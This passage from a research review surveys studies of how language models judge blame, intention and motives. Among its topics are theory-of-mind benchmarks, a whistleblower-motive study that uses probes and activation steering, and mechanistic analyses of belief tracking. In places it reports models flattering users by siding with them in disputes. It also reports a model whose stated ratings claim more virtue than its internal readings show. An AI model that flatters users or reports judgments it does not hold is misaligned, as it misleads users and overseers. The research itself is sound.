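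A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas didn't predict whether its judgements would shift as theirs did when a detail was added. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes 2.5, a much weaker model, agreed on 35%. But when the added detail was about consequences or suffering, OpenHermes's shifts correlated more closely with people's than GPT-4o mini's did. The human comparison covered only 20 dilemmas, so these correlations are imprecise.

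The largest recent study of blame is *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, by Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026). In one of its stories, set during an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, without knowing that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and chooses their building anyway. A soldier, who also knows, carries out the order, and the workers are injured. A model has to rate each person's responsibility and the blame they deserve as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

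Yu and colleagues kept the 7,639 questions on which two psychology experts agreed. The best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, gave the experts' answer 58% of the time, averaged over four styles of prompt. It was better at ranking the people in a story, with a correlation of 0.63 between its rankings and the experts'. A model might correctly blame the platoon leader more than the general but choose "low" for the general where the experts chose "no". Most models matched the experts less often on blame than on responsibility.

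The experts gave the same answer 86.8% of the time, and the researchers then removed the cases where the experts disagreed. Grok's 58% is well below that, even though its set of questions was easier. But two psychologists may agree more often than two members of the public would, so the gap between Grok and ordinary people could be smaller.

All these stories end in harm, which limits what they can show about intention. They can test whether a model blames an unaware general less than a platoon leader who knew, but not whether it would condemn a platoon leader who wrongly believed there were people in the building.

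*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models judged moral responsibility with human-like accuracy but systematically refused to act on those judgments when allocating scarce medical resources. Many people would consider this refusal a virtue, since hospitals don't normally treat patients according to how blameless they are. The models still differed from the people in the comparison, and a test of responsibility judgments alone would not have shown this.

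### When the outcome changes the intention

Grace's intention affects how people judge what she did, but their moral judgement of an act can also affect whether they think it was intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this in 2003 with a story that *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) retells. A company boss approves a profitable program, knowing that it will affect the environment, and says that only the profits matter. In one version the program harms the environment, and in the other it helps. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment, Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park whether the boss had affected the environment intentionally. When the program harmed the environment, 82% said yes, compared with 23% when it helped. This difference, known as the Knobe effect, appeared even though the boss's attitude was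 the same in both versions.

Like people, language models rate bad side effects as more intentional than good ones, at least after fine-tuning. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave six small and medium-sized open-weight models 80 stories, half with a good side effect and half with a bad one. The models rated how intentional each side effect was, from 0 to 10. Each model was tested before and after it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

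| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study with 20 of the same stories, 22 people showed a difference of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues link their results to a broader finding that models often amplify human biases, but only the two larger Gemma models exceeded the human figure. Llama and Mistral fell well short of it, partly because they also rated good side effects as fairly intentional. Llama 3.1 8B rated them 6.55 on average, compared with 4.47 for people.

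The researchers conclude that fine-tuning introduces the effect, but fine-tuning may instead teach models to answer the question. A model trained only to continue text may produce a plausible number while largely ignoring the story, and its ratings for good and bad side effects would then be about the same. Testing the untuned models on a rating task with an obvious answer would help separate these explanations.

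Raimondi and colleagues also looked for where in the model the effect arises. They ran a story through both versions of a model, copied the untuned model's internal state at one layer into the fine-tuned one, and let the fine-tuned model finish. At the best layer, the difference fell to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. They take this as evidence that a few middle and late layers encode the bias. However, a layer's state depends on all the layers before it, so copying it replaces the whole first part of the computation. The result shows that the effect depends on something fine-tuning changed in that part, but that change could be spread over many layers.

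The Knobe effect may not be a mistake. In one of the stories, Bill releases a gadget knowing that it will kill babies, and it seems reasonable to say that he killed them intentionally. But this doesn't explain why people don't also call a good side effect intentional when someone foresaw it. The effect is a problem for tests of theory of mind because answers about what someone intended may also depend on how bad the outcome was. A model's statement that someone meant harm is therefore weak evidence that it inferred the intention first and based its moral judgment on that.

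### Whether better theory of mind goes with more human judgments

*CoMMET*, a benchmark that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published in March, tests mental states and moral reasoning together. Its 591 illustrated stories follow a test for children in which the experimenter pauses to ask questions and corrects wrong answers before going on. The models answer in their own words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the answers. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. These are the results for stories that make sense without the pictures, when the models saw only the text:

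| | Stories about beliefs | Stories about morality, belief and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.1% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.2% | 3.6% |
| People (some of the stories) | 84.4% | 66.7% |

Models that did well on beliefs generally did well on the moral stories too. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which the paper does not report, is 0.89 for the seven models. This is weak evidence that one ability depends on the other, because strong models tend to be better at everything. Scores on stories about sarcasm and other non-literal remarks predict the moral scores nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.81. The moral stories also contain questions about belief, so the belief and moral scores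 overlap. The lower moral scores do not show that models are worse at moral reasoning, because a story with more questions gives a model more chances to lose credit for it.

SimpleToM, by contrast, found that the strongest models it tested were almost equally good at identifying who was unaware, but differed widely in their judgments. Above a certain level of accuracy, how well a model identifies what someone believes evidently doesn't determine how it will judge them.

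There seems to be no proper test of whether a model's moral judgments depend on the beliefs it infers. Researchers could ask a model what Grace believes, ask separately whether she did wrong, and repeat both questions after changing only her belief. If the judgment depends on the inferred belief, it should change in the stories where the model identifies the new belief and stay the same where it doesn't. The awareness reminders in SimpleToM come closest to such a test, since pointing out what the person knew changed the judgment.

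Free answers in *CoMMET* also show how a model can replace a belief with a motive. In the original children's test, Marie asks her father to pack the big cookie. From where he stands, he can see only a small one and a medium one, so he takes the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the largest cookie. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues told them that he had packed the medium one and asked why, the models suggested that the big one might be too large for a snack. This explanation implies that he overruled his daughter, when he had tried to do what she asked. The models had to work out his view from a picture, so they may have misread the picture rather than ignored his point of view.

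### Grading the reasons behind a verdict

Verdicts can also depend on details that have nothing to do with morality. In *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. The models had to answer with only "Case 1" or "Case 2". Relabeling the cases "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' decisions and often reversed their apparent preferences.

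They also found that the original study had distributed the victims' characteristics unevenly between the two labels. A model biased toward one label could therefore appear to prefer saving, for example, the young or the old. With a balanced set of cases, some models chose more or less at random on several characteristics. On cases without a real dilemma, models stayed accurate however the researchers worded the prompt. The models are old, but the problem affects any study that infers moral values from a choice between labels. Sauter and Schirmer guarded against it by asking about each dilemma in three wordings and both orders, 60 times in all.

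Written answers avoid this problem, and *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) gives a more basic reason to use them. It reviews 69 papers that test models' moral competence. In all but one, the model had to give verdicts, and in 48% it had to justify them. Three-quarters compared the model's answers with a reference standard, and only 15% assessed whether a verdict was within the range reasonable people could accept.

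Snoswell and colleagues argue that many moral questions have no single right answer, so researchers should grade the quality and consistency of the reasoning instead. They also object that nearly all the papers used scenarios in which someone had already selected the morally important facts. The question "Where does Sally think the marble is?" has a similar problem, because the wording already shows what matters.

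All three reviewers also helped put these ideas into practice in *Discerning What Matters*. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had six models and members of the public write answers about 12 published scenarios. Each answer had to identify the morally relevant facts, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five points.

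The researchers used these choices to calculate a coefficient β for each model, with the human answers set at zero. A model's chance of beating a human answer is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>). GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying relevant facts, so it should win about 58% of the time. GPT-4o was significantly better than the human writers on four of the five points, and no model was significantly worse on any.

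On 12 new scenarios that avoided moral language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, three models were now significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a β of −0.35, or a 41% chance of winning. The models still explained the facts they picked out, and drew conclusions from them, about as well as people did.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. Their comparison somewhat favored the humans, because they used each model's first answer but selected the best of several human answers to each scenario. The human writers also changed between the two experiments, and a stronger group in the second would have made the models look worse. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public. Either their training gives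 no advantage with everyday problems, or the people comparing the answers couldn't recognize it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be better at finding the relevant facts.

### Hearing one side of a dispute

On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The posts are messier than most of the stories psychologists use. They also make theory of mind harder, because the reader has to work out what the other person knew and wanted from an account by someone who was angry with them.

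A model that wants users to like it has an easy way out... 

Because training rewards answers people like, a model can agree with the poster to please them. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark built partly on posts from this forum, measures "social sycophancy", or protecting the user's self-image too much. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists four forms of it: validating the user's feelings or behavior, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of the situation, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side they are on.

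Accepting the user's description matters most for theory of mind. If a poster writes that her roommate ate her leftovers to spite her, a model that accepts this has adopted the poster's view of the roommate's intention instead of forming its own, even though the roommate may have thought the food was for sharing.

Part of *ELEPHANT* uses posts by people whom other Reddit users judged to be at fault. A model that blamed every poster would look completely free of sycophancy on these posts. A better check is to describe the same quarrel to the model once from each side. If it tells each person that the other was wrong, it has contradicted itself, and researchers can see this without deciding who was right.

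Besides sycophancy, the way a narrator tells the story can influence the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing such posts to change the point of view shifted verdicts systematically, even though the underlying conflict stayed the same. Models blamed narrators more, and wrote slightly more tentatively, when the narrators criticized themselves. Narrators' attempts to justify themselves tended to backfire.

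A purely sycophantic model would have reassured people who criticized themselves and agreed with people who justified themselves. The researchers suggest that models treat self-criticism as an honest admission and self-justification as a reason for suspicion. That can be sensible, since guilt is some evidence that a person knew they were doing wrong, but it would penalize people who blame themselves too easily. The researchers also acknowledge that the edits sometimes added new facts as well as changing the tone, so a changed verdict wasn't always a response to tone alone.

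At baseline, models blame the other person in 55.6% of cases. The researchers attribute this to the posts, because the forum's users also tend to find the poster not at fault. Models and users could still disagree about individual posts even if their totals are similar, and the users, like the models, have heard only one side.

Yu and colleagues turned some posts from the forum into short third-person stories with invented names, which removes the narrator's voice but still includes only the facts the narrator chose. The best response would often be to ask a question, such as whether the roommate knew whose food it was. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

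Researchers would need the absent person's own account to check what a model infers about them. They could recruit pairs of people who had quarreled, show a model one person's account, and ask it what the other had believed and wanted. The other person's account would be the reference answer, although people don't always remember or admit what they were thinking during an argument.

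## Which motives models name when asked why someone acted

People who agree that a doctor was right to report a fraud may still disagree about whether she acted from duty or from a wish to see a rival in trouble. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) compared the motives that people and language models attribute to a whistleblower. Compared with people, the models rated the whistleblower as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile. When one model explained a whistleblower's behavior in its own words, it hardly ever mentioned a wish to harm unless the story gave a reason for one.

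### The whistleblower story

Wu and Shi took their story and the human answers from a German psychological study. The reader imagines being a doctor at a clinic where a colleague, Dr. Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services nobody provided. Another colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version of the story, Bauer then tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

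Respondents rate 12 statements about Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). There are three statements for each motive:

| Motive | Psychologists' term | One of the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Deontic | Dr. Bauer wanted to do the right thing |
| Concern for others | Prosocial | Dr. Bauer wanted to help others |
| Self-interest | Individualistic | Dr. Bauer wanted to gain an advantage |
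| Wish to harm | Competitive | Dr. Bauer wanted to make others look bad |

A respondent can agree with several of these at once, since someone may report a fraud out of duty and also enjoy the culprit's embarrassment.

Two groups rated Bauer: 125 people who had responded to a university mailing list or a psychology magazine's website, and 742 members of an online panel. The panel read a slightly different version, in which they heard about the events some time afterwards. A third group of 201 people read a similar story and explained it in their own words.

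### Ratings of the whistleblower's motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had already given the story to GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model simulated 200 respondents per ending, whose ages, genders and student status resembled those of the human groups. Respondents also rated Bauer's character on 16 traits, such as honesty and loyalty. In each cell below, the first figure is the panel's average rating and the second is the average of the five models' scores.

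| Whom Bauer told | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Wish to harm | Good character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.3 / 2.7 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 3.3 / 3.6 | 1.9 / 1.5 | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| Compliance office | 5.1 / 5.8 | 3.4 / 5.1 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 4.1 / 4.8 |
| Authorities | 4.9 / 5.8 | 3.2 / 5.1 | 2.7 / 1.8 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 3.9 / 4.8 |
| Newspaper | 3.5 / 5.6 | 2.7 / 4.7 | 3.7 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 1.8 | 2.8 / 4.3 |

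People and models disagreed most about Bauer when he went to the newspaper. People suspected him of self-interest and a wish to harm, and rated his character only 0.2 points higher than when he kept quiet. The models rated it 1.6 points higher. A correlation can hide this disagreement. For the panel's version of the story, people's character ratings correlated with each model's at between 0.75 and 0.94, but Wu and Dreher warn that the correlation is based on only four averages.

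People also saw about as much concern for others in staying silent as in reporting, perhaps because someone who keeps quiet may be protecting a colleague. All five models saw more concern for others in reporting.

In October 2026, Wu and Shi repeated the ratings with Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, and with Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The next table shows how far each group of models' ratings differed from people's when Bauer reported the fraud, weighting the two human groups equally. Each range covers the three ways of reporting and every model in the group. Gemma's range for the wish to harm also includes the ending in which Bauer told nobody.

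| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | Within 0.4, except +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 | −1.89 to −0.56 |
| Wish to harm | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 | −2.35 to −0.69 |

The earlier models rated all the statements in one request, while Gemma and the Claude models rated them one at a time. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on rating the motives together. The Claude models answered with little or no thinking, so a model that reasoned about the case first might give different ratings.

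### What people and Gemma wrote

A rating scale, like a list of answer options, suggests ideas that a respondent might not have had. An average rating of 2 for the wish to harm could come from people who had already considered that motive and thought it unlikely, or from people who hadn't thought of it until they read the questionnaire.

Wu and Shi used the story the third group had read to find out which motives respondents volunteer. Stephan, who works for an insurance company, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the ending, he keeps quiet or tells the compliance office, the financial regulator or a newspaper. People wrote why they thought he had acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending.

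Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted the answers by motive, with their authorship hidden, and could assign several motives to one answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that named each motive, first for people and then for Gemma.

| Whom Stephan told | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Wish to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.1 / 2 | 53.2 / 13 | 80.9 / 100 | 8.5 / 0 |
| Compliance office | 72.5 / 35 | 49.0 / 87 | 33.3 / 44 | 11.8 / 0 |
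| Regulator | 74.1 / 35 | 53.7 / 19 | 25.9 / 4 | 9.3 / 0 |
| Newspaper | 44.9 / 25 | 34.7 / 34 | 28.6 / 5 | 16.3 / 1 |

Only one of Gemma's 400 completions named a wish to harm as a motive. Its rating of that motive was much closer to people's. When Bauer went to the newspaper, Gemma's rating was at least 2.7 out of 6, compared with 3.7 for people. So a model can give a motive a middling rating but almost never mention it.

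In the ending where Stephan kept quiet, all of Gemma's completions named self-interest as a motive, but only 13% named concern for others, which over half of the human participants mentioned.

Wu and Shi then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues. Gemma named a wish to harm in 55 to 93% of completions, depending on the ending. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving his armchair closer to a window left the figure at 0 to 7%. Gemma can evidently attribute a hostile motive when the story suggests one.

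With the grudge added, Gemma named a wish to harm in 69% of completions even when Stephan told nobody, although silence would normally protect the colleagues he resented. Gemma may have given this motive without checking whether it fitted his silence, and may partly have been repeating the grudge. The researchers didn't show the grudge sentence to people, so there is no way to tell whether Gemma gave it too much weight.

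The armchair sentence also raised the share of completions naming duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan told the compliance office, and lowered it from 35% to 9% when he told the regulator. Gemma's figures for duty and concern for others are therefore unstable, but Gemma rarely named a wish to harm with or without that sentence.

The format accounts for some of the difference between Gemma and people. The words "because he wanted to" lead naturally to a single goal, and Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion. On average, people named about 1.5 of the four motives per answer and Gemma named about one. But a wish to harm made up nearly 8% of the motives people named and only about 0.25% of Gemma's, so shorter answers can't explain the whole gap.

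The comparison is also between 201 people and repeated answers from one model. A person who thought duty was the most likely motive might name it every time they were asked, even if they believed there was a one-in-ten chance of malice. Gemma's figure may be near zero partly because it kept giving its best guess, and the human figure may come from a suspicious minority.

Sonnet's sorting is a smaller concern because its percentages for the human answers correlated at 0.91 with those of the original human coders, although it coded duty more often than they did. Wu received funding from Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Anthropic had no role in the study's design or analysis.

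### Internal readings of the same motives

Gemma's low hostility ratings could mean that it infers little hostility, or that it infers more than it reports, perhaps because its training discouraged accusing people who report fraud. Its high ratings for duty and concern could, conversely, overstate how much virtue it infers.

Wu and Shi looked for an answer in Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differ only in the stated motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that a neighbor keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he believes in following rules, worries about the dog, hopes to get the neighbor's larger flat, or wants to get the neighbor into trouble after an argument.

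For each motive, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to distinguish texts stating that motive from the others. They got an internal reading by applying each probe just before Gemma rated Dr. Bauer. For the expressed reading, they averaged the possible ratings from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability Gemma assigned to each.

They put both readings on one scale:

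position = (reading − average for opposite texts) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for opposite texts)

Duty and the wish to harm count as opposites, as do concern for others and self-interest. An expressed reading of 1 matches the model's average rating for texts that state the motive, and 0 matches its average for texts that state the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemma's duty ratings average 5 for texts that state duty and 2.5 for texts that state a wish to harm. If it rates Bauer 5.5 for duty, the expressed reading is (5.5 − 2.5) / (5 − 2.5) = 1.2.

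Before the main run, Wu and Shi registered a plan to judge the question on two endings:

| Motive | Compliance office, internal | Compliance office, expressed | Authorities, internal | Authorities, expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

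Gemma's ratings and internal readings are both low for self-interest and the wish to harm, so Wu and Shi conclude that the ratings do not leave out a hostile interpretation. For duty and concern, the ratings are well above the internal readings, so they conclude that the model attributes more virtue in its reports than it does internally.

The evidence that Gemma isn't hiding the wish to harm is good but not conclusive. For the compliance office, the difference for this motive is −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.06. The estimate is at the end of its interval, which suggests that the resampling used to calculate the interval pushed the results in one direction. Another standard method, which mirrors the interval around the estimate, would give −0.30 to −0.12 and exclude zero. Gemma may therefore hold back a little, though much less than the surplus it reports for duty.

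The probe for the wish to harm also used only layers 27 to 45 of Gemma's 48, just before the model answered. It could miss a suspicion that was represented earlier but was gone by then.

A second concern is that the probes may miss implied motives, because the researchers trained them on stated motives and Bauer's have to be inferred. They tested this by adding hints to the story. A reason for resentment raised Gemma's rating of the wish to harm by 0.20 and the internal reading by 0.24, so that probe does detect an implied motive. But when Bauer and Schmitt were rivals for a position, the rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 and the internal reading by only 0.03. A hint about the patients raised the rating of concern by 0.27 and the internal reading by 0.13.

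These probes may miss part of what Gemma infers. If so, some of the apparent surplus of concern comes from the measurement, and the probes' low reading for self-interest is weaker evidence that Gemma infers none.

Wu and Shi also point out that Gemma rated Bauer's duty higher than that of characters whose duty the text stated outright. This looks like exaggeration, but reporting a fraud may simply be a better example of doing the right thing than reporting a dog. Gemma overreported duty compared with its own internal reading, but when Bauer told the compliance office, the model's duty rating was 0.08 points below people's.

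### Changing the activations

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Wu and Shi therefore changed Gemma's activations to see whether its ratings would change accordingly. For each motive, they took the average activation for texts stating the motive and subtracted the average for the opposite texts. Just before Gemma answered, they added a multiple of this difference to its activations to strengthen the hostile motives, or subtracted it to weaken the benevolent ones.

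Each motive's rating could match people's average this way, at 0.88 of the difference for the wish to harm, 0.92 for self-interest, 0.27 for concern for others and 0.90 for duty. The rating for duty barely changed until 0.8 of the difference, and at the full difference it was 0.80 points below people's average.

No single push corrected Gemma's ratings of all four motives. The push that corrected the wish to harm also brought self-interest within 0.06 points of people's rating, but it raised concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points above people's rating. The push that corrected self-interest raised concern for others to 1.15 points above people's rating.

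Wu and Shi conclude that the pushes affect good and bad motives as groups, but that doesn't explain why pushing self-interest up also raised concern for others. The pushes may partly have made Gemma give higher or lower ratings regardless of the motive. The researchers recorded the activations just before Gemma rated each text, and a text that states a motive should get a high rating for that motive. The difference they added could therefore partly reflect whether Gemma was about to give a high or a low rating. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in their first experiment a similar push raised the wish to harm and left concern for others nearly unchanged.

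### Whether people's suspicions are right

Dr. Bauer is fictional, so nobody can check who is right about his motives. The story gives no sign of a grudge, and a reader who doesn't assume one is being fair to him. But a newspaper report will embarrass Schmitt in a way that a report to the compliance office might not, so people have some reason to be more suspicious of the newspaper report. Suspicion can also go too far. Wu and Shi point out that aggressive children and people with paranoia tend to see hostile intent where others don't.

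The results therefore show that models differ from these human groups, but not that the models judge whistleblowers less accurately. All the stories are about whistleblowing, which many people approve of, and models might name less charitable motives for someone who ends a friendship or refuses a loan. Only Gemma wrote free answers or had its activations read, so the Claude models might name different motives in free answers from the ones they rate.

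Testing whether models name the right motive would require cases in which the motive is known. The true stories that Wang and colleagues collected from teenagers come close, because the storyteller can at least explain their own reasons.

### Assuming that people are rational

Wu and Shi compare the charitable ratings to an earlier finding. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had models predict which of two gambles a person would choose, using nearly 10,000 problems that people had already answered. A 60% chance of $10 is worth $6 on average, so someone who cared only about average winnings would prefer it to a certain $5, but many people would take the $5.

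When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that pays most on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

The same models interpreted other people's choices much as people do. In a second task, they saw which bag of candies someone had picked and judged how much that person liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated with people's ranking at 0.97. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though their own choices often aren't rational.

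The two findings are therefore less alike than they seem. Models assume that others are rational, as people do, but make wrong predictions about behavior from that assumption. With whistleblowers, their interpretation itself differs from people's.

Newer models still overestimate people's rationality, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models in a game where players pick a number from 0 to 100 and have to anticipate what the others will pick.

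### Disputes and simulated survey respondents

If a manager asks a model to assess an employee's complaint about a colleague, and the model behaves as Gemma did, it will probably attribute the complaint to duty or concern without mentioning that the employee might want to hurt the colleague. This protects sincere complainants but is bad for someone facing a malicious accusation. Since blame depends partly on intention, overlooking a possible wish to harm could also affect how the model judges the employee.

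The accused colleague might reverse the assessment by mentioning an old quarrel. One sentence was enough to make Gemma name a wish to harm in most of its completions, so the assessment could depend on which party thinks to supply a motive. A manager could ask the model directly whether the complaint might be malicious, but the manager, rather than the model, would then have raised the possibility.

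Surveys that use simulated respondents risk collecting believable verdicts based on unrepresentative reasons. If a hospital tested a whistleblowing policy on the five earlier models, it would conclude that staff prefer internal reports to leaks, which matches the human ratings. But it would also conclude that staff think well of a colleague who goes to the press, although people rated that colleague hardly better than one who kept quiet.

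Simulating more varied respondents may not help much. Wu and Dreher found that making a simulated respondent almost 16 years older changed a model's motive ratings by at most 0.22 points. Attributing a wish to harm to Bauer also lowered ratings of his character less in four of the five models than it did in people.

Wu and Shi argue that researchers can adjust a model's answers to correct for overreported virtue, but not for a motive that the model barely registers. For average ratings, though, a simple adjustment would correct both problems. Gemma rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on the ending, so adding 0.7 to each of its ratings would bring every average within 0.3 points of the human average. But researchers can calculate that correction only if they have already surveyed people about the same story.

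## What happens inside the models, and whether it counts as theory of mind

Researchers can agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether it has theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of this disagreement to two meanings of the term. Some researchers use it to mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others use it to mean that the model reaches those answers by the same computation people do.

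Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test. An animal passes if it sees its reflection and touches a red mark on its forehead, which researchers take as a sign that it recognizes itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but the test could still work for animals.

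The same result can therefore mean quite different things:

| Result | If matching answers is enough | If the computation has to match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks | It did about as well as a six-year-old | The score means little until we know how GPT-4 got it |
| GPT-3.5 failed when the popcorn bag was transparent | It lost a few points | It probably wasn't reasoning as people do |
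| People failed half of the similar alterations | The model is more like people than it seemed | Some failures may have nothing to do with theory of mind |

Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard. A stricter version also requires the computation to be a theory, meaning a causal model that predicts actions from mental states and can be run backwards to infer mental states from actions. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this. People may instead imagine what they would do themselves, or infer mental states directly from visible cues.

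Scores alone can't show which computation a model uses. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. A wrong answer can also mislead. If a story adds "She cannot smell what is in the bag", a reader may suspect that the label matters, since writers usually mention such things for a reason. Several groups have therefore looked inside the models.

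### Looking up what a character knows

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studchies how Llama 3 70B answers questions about stories like this one. Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model has 80 layers, which process the text one after another. Prakash and colleagues found these steps:

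| Layers | Place in the text | What the model represents there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | The names and containers | Their order: Bob and the jar come first, Carla and the cup second |
| 33–38 | The word "coffee" | Second person, second container, second drink |
| By 34 | The end of the question | Second person, second container |
| 34–52 | The end of the question | Second drink |
| After 56 | The end of the question | Coffee |

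They call the process a lookback. The model puts one label next to a piece of information and a matching label at the point where it will need that information, then uses the match to retrieve it. Here it does this twice, going from "second person, second container" to "second drink", and from there to "coffee". This is a sensible method for a system that processes the story before it has any information about which facts the question will require.

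The best evidence comes from running the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and copying its internal state at the end of the question into its run on the original story. When the researchers copied the state after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied state must have represented something like "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

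The model uses a third lookback to account for what characters can see. If Bob can't see Carla, the right answer about his belief is "unknown", as the prompt specifies. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer is "coffee". The model seems to label the sentence about observing and use that label to retrieve information about Carla. The researchers couldn't determine exactly what it retrieves, because their stories had only two characters.

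Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model solves the task systematically rather than by superficial associations. The "beer" result supports this well, since no memorized story would produce it. But the model could use the first two lookbacks equally well to answer what Carla poured into the cup, a question that doesn't involve her mind. The third is closer to theory of mind, though the story states outright who can see whom. Also, a character who can't see the other only lacks knowledge, whereas Sally has a false belief. The experiments used 80 cases that the model answered correctly, so they don't explain its errors, such as the shallow answers in HopToM.

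### Outdated beliefs and outdated photographs

Psychologists have a control for the Sally-Anne story in which a photograph takes the place of a belief. If someone photographs an object and then moves it, the picture shows the old location, but nobody has to be mistaken. Sahin and colleagues used this control in November 2026 to find out whether Qwen2.5-14B has machinery specifically for beliefs. They also added a version in the programming language Python:

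| | Outdated | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move it |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck | The photographer takes it afterwards |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, so `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes | `b = a`, so `b` changes too |

The researchers examined the model's 1,920 attention heads, the components that move information between places in the text. They copied one head's output from one prompt into another and measured how much the answer changed. Some pairs of prompts had the same correct answer but differed in whether the belief was outdated, and others differed only in the correct answer.

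Two largely separate groups of attention heads mattered. Divergence heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, respond to whether a belief still matches the world. Retrieval heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46, fetch the answer. When the researchers removed the signal that a belief was outdated, the retrieval heads shifted from the old location towards the current one. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence heads determine which value to fetch, the old or the new, and that a lookback fetches it.

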